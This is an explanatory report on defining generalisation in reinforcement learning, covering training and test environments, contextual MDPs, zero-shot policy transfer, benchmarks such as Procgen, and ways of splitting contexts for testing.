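# Defining generalisation in reinforcement learning: training and test environments, training budgets, and zero-shot or adaptive testing

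## Why an agent must be tested outside its training environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step, it receives a description of the current situation and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and the next situation. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward.

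In this report, an agent generalises if it also does well in environments where it never trained. For a long time, most researchers did not test for this. When several groups did, around 2018, they found that agents with perfect training scores could fail almost completely in environments that differed only in layout.

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a tuple $M = (S, A, R, T, p)$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition. The distribution of starting states is $p(s_0)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends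 only on the current state and action.

A small maze game from *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this. In the simplest version, the agent is in an otherwise empty room of 9 × 9 squares with five objects. The state is the position of the agent and the remaining objects, and the actions are up, down, left, right and stay. Two objects give a reward of +1 each, two give −1 each, and the fifth, a key, gives 0.1 and ends the game. Walking into a wall gives −0.01. If the agent has not taken the key within 200 steps, the game ends with a reward of −1.

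One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The best possible return in this maze is 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. An untrained agent that moves at random will usually run out of time and finish with a negative return.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return,

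$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and the expectation runs over starting states, the policy's choices and the transitions. If episodes have no fixed end the sum may be infinite. Researchers then usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

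Often the agent cannot see the whole state. If the maze agent saw only the squares next to it, two corners of the room would look the same. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations $O$ and a function $\phi$ that maps each state to an observation. A policy that depends only on the current observation has to act identically in both corners, but a policy with memory, which also uses the episode's history, can distinguish them by how the agent reached them. Memory also lets an agent use the first part of an episode to work out what kind of environment it is in.

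### Held-out data, and why reinforcement learning did without it

The idea of testing on unseen cases comes from supervised learning, where a program learns a function $f$ from labelled examples, say photographs with the name of the animal in each. The usual assumption is that the examples $(x, y)$ are independent and identically distributed: each one is a separate draw from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the function is on one example. What one wants to know is the expected loss on a fresh draw, and what one can compute is the average over the $n$ training examples:

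$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad \hat{L}(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}.$$

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) defines the out-of-sample error as the expected size of the difference between the training loss and $L(f)$. This difference can be large when a function overfits. For example, a flexible enough function can store all $n$ answers and reach zero training loss, yet still be useless on a new photograph. To estimate $L(f)$ fairly, we can hold some examples out of training and compute the function's average loss on them. This works because the held-out examples come from $\mathcal{D}$ and had no influence on $f$.

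Zhang and colleagues point out that the classical reinforcement learning problem has no separate test stage. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in one environment, and that reward is its score. In 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues) still described training and testing in the same environments as customary on the most common benchmarks.

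Researchers had reasons for testing agents in their training environments. If an agent will work in exactly the environment where it trains, its training score is the one that matters. There was also no fixed data set to split into training and test sets, because the agent's own actions determine what data it sees. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) suggests a more mundane reason, that getting an agent to solve its training task at all was hard enough.

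Researchers in the field originally used "generalisation" to mean an agent's ability to cope with new states, or new pairs of state and action, within a single MDP. An agent with a camera will hardly ever see the same image twice, so it has to estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar states it has visited. This sense is still in use. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured overfitting on a validation set of transitions (single moves from one state to the next), which requires only one environment. It identified high temporal-difference error on these transitions as the main cause of poor performance. This error is the mismatch between the agent's estimate of a state's value and the estimate it would form one step later.

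The distinction between new states and new environments depends partly on how the problem is described. A simulator usually takes its randomness from a seed, a number that fixes every random choice. Such a simulator can be described as a single stochastic MDP or as a family of deterministic MDPs, one for each seed. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality* therefore separates two layers of memorisation. An agent may do well only on the seeds it trained on, or it may handle every seed of one MDP but fail when the MDP itself changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues formally describe their mazes as one MDP with many starting states, although it is just as natural to call each maze a separate environment. Their results depend on the fact that they kept some mazes out of training, not on which description they chose.

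### Evaluation overfitting

The first systematic complaint was about the designers of algorithms more than the agents. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation overfitting" for when an algorithm does well in an experiment but not across the range of conditions the experiment is supposed to represent, which they called the target distribution.

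Whiteson and colleagues worried mainly about what they called environment overfitting. A designer with a simulator can generate unlimited data, and so can try out any number of learning rates, starting values and ways to describe the state. By the time of the official test, much of what the designer has learned about the environment has gone into the algorithm. In the extreme case, the algorithm learns nothing. For example, the best policy is well known for Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A program with that policy built in would beat every program that has to learn it. Whiteson and colleagues thought this kind of bias was mostly unintentional, which makes it harder to rule out.

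They proposed drawing the test environments at random from a distribution, so that the designer could not know which ones would come up and tune the agent to them. They demonstrated this on a technique that divides the range of each observed quantity into cells and learns a value for each cell. One version of the agent adjusted its cells to the values it met, a second used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a third received the exact range of each environment in advance. The environments were randomly altered variants of Mountain Car and two other classic tasks, with noise in the dynamics and with observations stretched, shifted or distorted. For each version, they tried 3,024 parameter settings on 25 sampled environments, then tested the best setting on 100 new ones.

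The adaptive agent clearly beat the fixed-range agent on all three tasks and roughly matched the agent with inside information. In a single environment it would have had no advantage, since a designer could look up the range. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they chose the distribution to favour the adaptive agent, so the result is weak evidence of how useful the technique is in practice. It does show that an experiment in one environment cannot detect this kind of ability.

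They also distinguished fitting from overfitting. An algorithm specialised to its target distribution is fit, however narrow that distribution is, but it is overfit when it is specialised to the test at the expense of the target. So one cannot call an agent overfit until somebody has said which environments it is meant for.

The 2011 paper was too optimistic about data overfitting, where the learned policy itself is tied to the particular data it trained on. It claimed that this is typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, because the evaluator can always generate fresh data.

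### Perfect scores on the training mazes

Seven years later, Zhang and colleagues tested for this. In their maze game, a seed fixes the layout of each maze, or level. They trained agents on pools of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and kept a separate pool for testing. Several copies of the agent played the training levels in parallel and sent updates to a shared neural network. Another copy used the latest version of the network to play only test levels and sent no updates, so the test levels did not influence learning.

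The experiment compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so what it learns about an object in one corner carries over to the others. A multi-layer perceptron connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and has no built-in way to carry that learning across positions. The figures below are average returns in the empty 9 × 9 room for the three of 20 training runs with the highest training reward.

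| Training levels | Training return, both networks | Test return, convolutional | Test return, perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Every agent in the table has the maximum training score, but returns on new mazes range from the maximum down to the negative values expected of an agent that had learned nothing. The training score also does not show the difference between the two networks, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

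A second experiment showed how much the agents could memorise. The experimenters flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, separately for each training level. A diamond might be good in one maze and bad in the next, so there was no rule to learn. Convolutional agents trained on 1,000 such levels still earned 2.0 on them, but earned −0.1 on the test levels.

Without a test set, adding randomness during evaluation would not have reliably exposed this problem. Researchers working with Atari games already used such randomness to guard against memorised action sequences. Brute, a search program that looks for good fixed sequences of actions and never looks at the screen, had once outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Such sequences fail under "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the one the agent chose.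 But maze agents trained on 10 levels kept high scores on those levels under sticky actions, because an agent pushed one square off its route stepped back onto it. Random starting positions did not reliably expose the problem either, though in one maze with internal walls, an agent that had solved the level from its usual start made no progress from a different square. On an unseen maze, the same agent took one nearby object and then stayed in its corner until time ran out, losing about half a point to collisions with walls.

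Fresh data therefore helps only if it comes from environments the agent did not train on. More episodes on the same ten mazes, with or without noise, will still overestimate how well the agent generalises.

These results come from toy mazes and small networks, and with 10,000 training levels the convolutional agents did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. But the same pattern turned up elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit to surprisingly large training sets in CoinRun, a game built to generate distinct training and test levels. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents also overfit in standard simulators, but generalised well there once the training data were diverse enough. Zhao and colleagues found that choosing algorithms by training performance, as the field usually did, led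 to the wrong choice when the aim was to generalise.

### Four things a definition must fix

If the training score is not enough, an agent must be tested in other environments, but "other environments" is too vague to define the test. The two main experiments above both tested agents on something new, yet they measured quite different abilities. Four choices explain the difference.

Defining generalisation starts with specifying the collection of environments. Zhang and colleagues varied the layout of a maze but kept its rules the same, while Whiteson and colleagues changed the dynamics and the observations. An agent might handle one kind of change and fail at the other.

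The split sets which environments in the collection the agent may train in and which are for testing. The same maze agent does very badly on the test levels when it trains on 10 levels, and perfectly when it trains on 10,000.

The training budget sets how much experience the agent may gather before the test. It affects the result even when the training and test environments stay the same. For a few of the maze agents with small training pools, the test return fell as training went on, while the training return stayed at its maximum. These agents would have generalised better if training had stopped earlier.

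Finally, experimenters must decide whether the agent may learn during the test. The maze agents' networks did not learn from the test levels. In the 2011 experiment, each agent had 70,000 steps to learn in every test environment, so the experimenters compared how well algorithms learn in new environments. Under that rule, the agent stuck in its corner might eventually have learned to get out.

Kirk and colleagues make all four choices in a single definition. They use the contextual MDP, a collection of MDPs with a label that determines which one the agent faces. They score the agent on a single episode, with no earlier data from the test environment.

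## The formal definition: a collection of environments split by context

A game has four closed doors, with a reward of 1 behind one of them. The agent opens one door and the episode ends. The reward may be behind a different door in the next episode, and the agent gets no clue about which door to choose.

The context of this game is the number of the rewarded door. In general, a context is whatever determines which environment the agent faces, such as a seed, a label or a list of physical parameters. The door game has four contexts and so four versions. An experimenter can train an agent on some versions and test it on others. Kirk and colleagues build their definition of zero-shot generalisation on this idea.

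### The contextual MDP

A contextual Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the whole collection of environments treated as one object. Kirk and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c)).$$

The actions $A$, observations $O$, reward function $R$, transition function $T$ and observation function $\phi$ play the same roles as in a POMDP. The definition adds a set of contexts $C$ and a probability $p(c)$ for each context. $S'$ is the underlying state space, which holds everything that can change during an episode. The prime marks the underlying state, not the next state. The full state is a pair $(s', c)$ in the full state space $S' \times C$. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a context from $p(c)$ and then a starting state from $p(s'|c)$.

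The context must stay the same until the episode ends. If $x$ and $y$ are underlying states, this condition reads

$$T\big((y, \tilde{c}) \,|\, (x, c), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \tilde{c} \neq c.$$

The context can affect the rewards, the transitions, the starting states and what the agent observes. Only the set of actions must be the same in every context. Fixing one context $c$ gives a single environment, $\mathcal{M}_c$, which Kirk and colleagues call a context-MDP. In the door game, $\mathcal{M}_3$ is the version with the reward behind door 3.

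Because the context is fixed, every episode belongs to exactly one environment. If the context could change mid-episode, a training episode might enter an environment reserved for testing. But Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that static contexts fit the real world badly. For example, friction changes when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass, and the robot's own actions drain its battery. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) lets the context change at random during an episode. One can also keep the context fixed and move friction and battery charge into $S'$. The terrain map can then serve as the context, since it does not change during the episode.

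### Restricting the contexts and scoring a policy

To split the collection, an experimenter picks a subset of contexts $C' \subseteq C$. The restricted CMDP, $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$, is the same as before except that contexts outside $C'$ no longer occur. The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so each is divided by their sum:

$$p'(c) = \begin{cases} p(c)/Z & \text{if } c \in C' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \quad Z = \sum_{c \in C'} p(c).$$

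Suppose each door in the example has probability 1/4. If we keep only doors 1, 2 and 3, then $Z = 3/4$ and each now has probability 1/3.

The expected return of a policy in a CMDP is its average over contexts,

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ is the ordinary expected return in the single environment $\mathcal{M}_c$. An average can hide a lot. A policy that earns 1 in half of the environments and 0 in the rest has the same score as one that earns 1/2 everywhere.

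Now take a policy that opens door 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each and never opens door 4. It earns 1/3 on average in $\mathcal{M}_1$, $\mathcal{M}_2$ and $\mathcal{M}_3$, and 0 in $\mathcal{M}_4$. Its expected return depends on which contexts we include:

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{\{1,2,3\}}) = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{\{4\}}) = 0, \qquad \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

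If the training contexts are {1, 2, 3}, the policy earns 1/3 in training. It earns 0 if the test contains only door 4, and 1/4 if the test includes all four doors.

Let $q_i$ be the probability that a policy opens door $i$. Its return on the training contexts is $(q_1 + q_2 + q_3)/3$, which reaches its maximum of 1/3 exactly when $q_4 = 0$, so every policy that is optimal in training fails completely in context 4. On all four contexts together, every policy earns $(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4)/4 = 1/4$, so a trained agent would score the same as an untrained one on that test.

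### The zero-shot policy transfer problem

Kirk and colleagues call the central problem zero-shot policy transfer. One specifies it by choosing a CMDP and two subsets of its contexts, $C_{train}$ and $C_{test}$. The task is to produce a policy with the highest possible expected return on the test contexts,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}}),$$

using only experience from the training CMDP, $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{train}}$. A training budget limits this experience to $N_s$ environment steps and $N_e$ episodes. "Zero-shot" means that the policy enters each test episode with no earlier data from that environment.

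The policy has the form $\pi: H[O,A] \to A$, where $H[O,A]$ is the set of possible histories of observations, actions and rewards. It may therefore have memory.

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) describes the typical case, where no test context appears in training. The definition also allows $C_{test}$ to contain the training contexts, as when we test the door policy on all four doors.

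The definition also doesn't assume that the environments have anything in common. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a CMDP where generalisation is impossible without prior knowledge of the new contexts. The door game with door 4 held out is an example. More training even makes the agent worse at the held-out context, because an agent that tries door 4 during training learns that it never gives a reward.

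Researchers must add assumptions about how the environments resemble each other for generalisation to be possible. One candidate is smoothness, where similar contexts have similar transition probabilities and rewards. A slightly heavier pole, for instance, should fall in almost the same way. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) proves that zero-shot generalisation does not require this smoothness, which constrains every state and action, including those irrelevant to the policies of interest.

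### Procgen in these terms

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games that fits the definition well. In each game, a program generates levels from a numerical seed, which determines the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. The table matches the symbols to the door game and to one Procgen game.

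| Symbol | Door game | One Procgen game |
|---|---|---|
| $C$, the contexts | doors 1 to 4 | all level seeds |
| $p(c)$ | 1/4 for each door | equal for all seeds |
| $S'$, the underlying states | all doors closed, or one open | positions and condition of everything in the level |
| $A$, the actions | open door 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 15 controller actions |
| $O$ and $\phi$, what the agent sees | four identical closed doors | a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels |
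| $R$, the reward | 1 for the right door, otherwise 0 | the game's points |
| $T$, the transitions | opening any door ends the episode | the rules of the game |
| $C_{train}$ | {1, 2, 3} | 200 seeds |
| $C_{test}$ | {4}, or all four | all seeds |
| $N_s$ and $N_e$ | left open | 25 million steps, no limit on episodes |

Each Procgen game is its own CMDP, so the benchmark contains 16 separate transfer problems. Researchers look for an algorithm that does well on all of them, but train a new agent for each game. A high Procgen score therefore does not show that an agent trained on one game could play another.

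The 200 levels and 25 million steps apply to the benchmark's easy setting. For the hard setting, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and train for 200 million steps, but their protocol for measuring generalisation does not explicitly limit training length. Two groups could therefore follow the protocol with very different values of $N_s$.

Nobody can play every seed, so researchers estimate $J(\pi)$ from a sample. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains on the first 200 levels of each game and averages 100 evaluation runs on the full distribution. The full distribution includes the 200 training levels, but they are such a small share of it that they hardly affect the average. Cobbe and colleagues therefore describe the test both as the full distribution and as unseen levels.

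This standard protocol samples the training levels with equal probability. Kirk and colleagues also define a variant with controllable context, where the learning algorithm can choose how often to sample each training context and change this during training. For example, it could sample levels that the agent has not yet solved more often. The test stays the same, and the only condition on training is that $p_{train}(c) = 0$ for every context outside $C_{train}$.

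This freedom matters because the frequency of contexts can change what an agent learns. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, analyses a game with two contexts and two actions, where the agent sees the context and makes a single choice. The policy's preference for an action has one part that varies with the context and a bias that is the same in both. The paper proves that REINFORCE, a standard learning rule, produces a policy that responds to the context if the two contexts come up about equally often in training. If one context is much more common, the learner can raise its average reward by increasing the bias towards the action that suits that context, and the resulting policy generalises poorly. A list of the training contexts would not reveal this problem, because both contexts are in the training set.

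### Observed and hidden contexts

The definition leaves open whether the agent can see the context. Formally, the context is observed if every observation consists of two parts, one about the underlying state and one that is the context itself:

$$O = O' \times C, \qquad \phi(s', c) = (\phi'(s'), c).$$

Otherwise the context is hidden, and the CMDP is only partially observable. Observing the context does not always make the CMDP fully observable, because $\phi'$ may still hide parts of the underlying state.

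How much reward an agent loses when the context is hidden depends on whether different contexts call for different actions. Biedenkapp gives a minimal example where the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the context can earn 1 every time, but if both contexts are equally likely, an agent that cannot see it earns 1/2 on average whatever it does. The door game has the same structure with four options, so an agent that saw the number of the rewarded door could always open it.

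In practice there are intermediate cases. A Procgen agent does not see the seed, but it sees the level that the seed produced, which is much more useful. In the grid world that Weltevrede and colleagues use, the first state shows the walls, the doorways and the goal, which together identify the task completely. Gravity and friction do not appear in any single observation. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer such quantities from a short history of observations and actions. The network learns by predicting the next observation, which it can do well only if it captures how the environment responds to the agent.

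The context may also be available in training but not in testing, since its parameters can be read from a simulator but not from the real world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) studies this case with racing cars. At test time, the agent has to infer the context, for example from its own history. This fits the definition as long as the trained policy needs only observations, even if the learning algorithm uses the context during training.

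Observing the context may not help an agent in a new environment. Suppose the door agent sees the number of the rewarded door and trains on doors 1 to 3. If it learns a separate rule for each door ("on seeing 1, open door 1", and so on), it has no rule for door 4. It succeeds there only if it has learned to open whichever door's number it sees. The training return is 1 whether it learns the separate rules or the general one.

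*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) develops this point with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows. The map contains all the information the robot needs, but after training on only a few zoos the robot cannot be sure what a new map means. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability because part of the context is, in effect, hidden from the agent.

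### Why ordinary randomness is not context

If every simulator seed counted as a context, a board game with dice would become a CMDP in which each possible sequence of rolls is a separate environment. Training on a subset of contexts would then mean reusing the same few sequences of rolls.

Kirk and colleagues assume that an environment draws its ordinary randomness afresh each time, and they do not treat the seed behind it as context. They reason that nobody can control this kind of randomness in the real world. The developers of a delivery robot can choose which cities to train it in, but not when a gust of wind will hit it.

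Suppose the right door in our example gave a reward only nine times in ten. The context would still be which door is right, since the experimenter can reserve door 4 for the test. Whether the door gives a reward each time would be ordinary randomness, present in both training and testing. The sticky actions in Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments were also ordinary randomness, because they disturbed the agent's path through a maze without changing the maze.

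A Procgen seed counts as context because the experimenter chooses 200 seeds for training and the agent meets those same levels repeatedly. The seed accounts for all the randomness in a level because Cobbe and colleagues made the transitions deterministic in all 16 games. Even the seemingly random movements of the enemies in Chaser depend on the level seed. An agent that repeats the same actions on a training level will therefore always get the same result.

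### Earlier versions of the model

The idea of a family of MDPs that differ in a fixed parameter is older than the name CMDP. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) is motivated by tasks such as swinging bats of different lengths and weights. In its model, a parameter vector $\theta$ comes from a prior $P_\Theta$ at the start of each task and stays the same until the next one. It changes the transition function, $T(s'|s,a,\theta)$, but not the reward function.

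One of their test problems was to balance a pole on a cart, with poles of different masses and lengths. These parameters changed how the pole moved but not the best policy, which is always to move the cart towards the side where the pole is falling. Two contexts can therefore differ physically but have the same best policy. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) later allowed hidden parameters to change the reward as well. This covers, for example, a robot arm moving a load of unknown weight to an unknown destination.

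Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the name CMDP in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their main example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, gender and location, which the site may not know. They defined a CMDP as a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M}(c))$, where $\mathcal{M}(c)$ maps each context to an MDP. They evaluated an agent by the total reward it lost over all its episodes, compared with an agent that knew the context each time, and did not use training and test sets.

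Hallak and colleagues considered making the context part of the state but decided against it. Because the context never changes within an episode, the enlarged state space would split into parts with no transitions between them. They thought this would make the model less able to generalise, presumably because a learner that treats the same situation in two contexts as unrelated states has to learn about it twice.

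Despite the objection of Hallak and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues wrote the state as a pair $(c, s')$. The objection is weaker for neural networks, which can take the context as a separate input and share what they learn across contexts. Ghosh and colleagues also added the split, in which the agent trains on a subset of contexts and is tested on the full CMDP. Kirk and colleagues adopted this form and extended it to any test subset, to hidden as well as observed contexts, and to learners that control which training contexts they sample.

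The two forms usually describe the same collections of environments, and both are still in use. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity* uses the function from contexts to MDPs, while SPARC follows Kirk and colleagues. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that most work on zero-shot generalisation now uses some kind of CMDP.

### Sets and distributions

The earlier models also treated context probabilities differently. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assumed a distribution over the parameters, whereas Hallak and colleagues let the environment choose contexts in any way, even adversarially. Kirk and colleagues use a single distribution $p(c)$ for the whole collection, and the training and test CMDPs both take their probabilities from it.

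This limits the tests that their definition can express. Restriction divides all the remaining probabilities by the same number $Z$, so for any two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the subset,

$$\frac{p'(c_1)}{p'(c_2)} = \frac{p(c_1)/Z}{p(c_2)/Z} = \frac{p(c_1)}{p(c_2)}.$$

The experimenter can remove contexts but cannot change the relative frequencies of those that remain. If one remaining context was twice as common as another before the restriction, it is still twice as common afterwards.

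Suppose the reward is equally likely to be behind any of four doors in training, but in the test it is behind door 1 in 70% of episodes and behind each of the others in 10%. A policy that always opens door 1 and a policy that always opens door 2 both earn 0.25 on average in training, but in the test they earn 0.7 and 0.1. If we described the contexts only as sets, then $C_{train} = C_{test} = \{1,2,3,4\}$, which would make the test identical to training and give both policies 0.25. Such changes are common outside the laboratory. For example, a medical system might be used in two hospitals that see the same types of patient in very different proportions.

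Several recent papers avoid the problem by defining two distributions over contexts, $p_{train}$ and $p_{test}$ (some write $p_{eval}$). The score is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{test}}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big].$$

Röder and colleagues define their goal this way. So do Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They train agents on simulated bodies with varying mass, friction and motor strength, and their narrowest training condition uses a single standard setting of these parameters. If $p(c)$ were spread over a continuous range, we could not restrict it to that setting, because any single point would have probability zero and we would have to divide by zero. With a separate $p_{train}$, we can put all the probability on that setting.

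We can rewrite any split by sets with two distributions, taking $p_{train}$ and $p_{test}$ to be the restricted versions of $p(c)$. The reverse requires a trick. We could give door 1 seven labels and each of the other doors one, and make all ten labels equally likely. Testing on all ten labels would give the required proportions, and training on one label per door would keep the doors equally likely. But six of the test labels would count as unseen contexts, even though they all refer to door 1.

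Sets of contexts are still common. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses one set for training and two for evaluation, one inside the training range and one outside it, and weights all training contexts equally. SPARC likewise uses a uniform distribution over each of its two subsets. A set is enough when all contexts are equally likely and the experimenter only wants to know how an agent performs in new ones.

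Sets also make explicit which environments the agent trained on, which a distribution can obscure. If a paper reports that $p_{train}$ is uniform over all Procgen levels, its agent may have trained on a new level in every episode, or on 200 levels drawn once at the start. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using a finite list of environments for training and a distribution $P_{test}$ for testing.

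## How training and test environments can differ

The definition of zero-shot policy transfer allows any choice of training and test contexts. Some test environments are almost indistinguishable from the training environments. In others, like the door game with door 4 held out, nothing the agent has learned helps. A test score therefore means little unless we know how the training and test contexts are related. The experimenter's options depend on whether the contexts are just seeds or include factors the experimenter can set directly, such as friction.

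### Splits by seed

The seeds that generate a game's levels have no meaningful order, so level 17 is no more like level 18 than like level 90,000. An experimenter therefore cannot choose test levels that lie slightly or far beyond the training levels. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to train on one seed, a small sample, or all seeds except a few held out for the test.

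Training on one seed is the hardest case, and Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that uses it. They illustrate the difficulty with NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. An agent that learns from scratch on one level may encounter things on other levels that it has never seen, and we have no reason to expect it to handle them.

A sample of training levels is small if an agent can do well on it without doing well on the other levels. Procgen's sample of 200 levels is small in this sense, and so was Zhang and colleagues' pool of 10 mazes. Their pool of 10,000 was large enough that the convolutional agents, at least, did as well on new mazes as on the training mazes.

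In other benchmarks, agents train on every seed except a few held out for testing. MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles, is often used this way. The agent gets a new level in almost every training episode, and the test levels come from the same generator. An agent that does well in training will fail this test only if it has memorised individual levels, which is difficult when there are so many. Kirk and colleagues regard it as a weak test of generalisation that mostly measures how well an algorithm learns. They still want it to become the standard in all reinforcement learning research, because it is better than testing agents in the environments where they trained.

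Seeds also make it hard to identify what has changed. Two Procgen levels can differ in layout, graphics and enemies at once, so we cannot tell which difference caused a low test score. Kirk and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that combine seeds with adjustable factors. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a program generates the floor plans, but the researcher can control the visual features.

### What can vary

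A context can change where an episode starts, how the environment responds to actions, what the agent observes, and what earns reward. All four can vary for a self-driving car, one of Kirk and colleagues' examples. The city determines where the car starts, the road surface affects how it brakes, the weather and time of day change its camera images, and the destination determines what counts as success.

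Researchers have not studied these differences equally. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Rearranging or recolouring objects is usually easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

When the reward varies between contexts, the agent needs some way to find out what it is supposed to do. The door game gives no clue about which door is rewarded, so even unlimited training in all four contexts could not raise the average return, and a score on such a test does not measure generalisation.

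The solution is to include the goal in the observation, for example as a written instruction. One policy can then succeed in every context by following the instruction, just as a self-driving car can make any journey if given the destination. A generalisation benchmark designed this way meets the requirement in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality* that a single policy can be optimal in all of its environments.

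Hidden dynamics are often less of a problem. An agent with memory can discover how slippery a road is by driving on it. It can also learn about a hidden reward function from the rewards it receives, but only if they arrive early enough to be useful. In the door game, they arrive too late because the episode ends as soon as the agent opens a door.

### Interpolation, unseen combinations and extrapolation

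When experimenters can set the factors directly, they can decide how far the test goes beyond training. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with two factors, friction $f$ and gravity $g$. Each training environment holds one factor at 1 and sets the other between 0.5 and 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two line segments that meet at $(1, 1)$.

| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
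|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | interpolation |
| 1 | 1 | interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | unseen combination of seen values |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | unseen combination of seen values |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | extrapolation in both factors |

Interpolation tests whether the agent copes with values inside the range it trained on. Experimenters can make this harder by leaving a gap in the range, for example by training with friction from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1, then testing at 0.75. An unseen combination pairs values that the agent has met separately but never together. An extrapolation test includes at least one value outside the training range.

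Kirk and colleagues also define unseen combinations geometrically, as contexts outside the training set but inside its convex hull. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains the training set and every straight line segment between two points in the region. This definition does not match their own examples. Every training context satisfies $f + g \geq 1.5$, so every point in the hull does too, but $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.9)$ are outside the hull because they add up to only 1.0 and 1.4. A context such as $(0.8, 0.8)$ is an unseen combination under either definition, but it is closer to the training contexts than $(0.5, 0.5)$ is, so the difficulty of a test on "unseen combinations" may depend on the definition.

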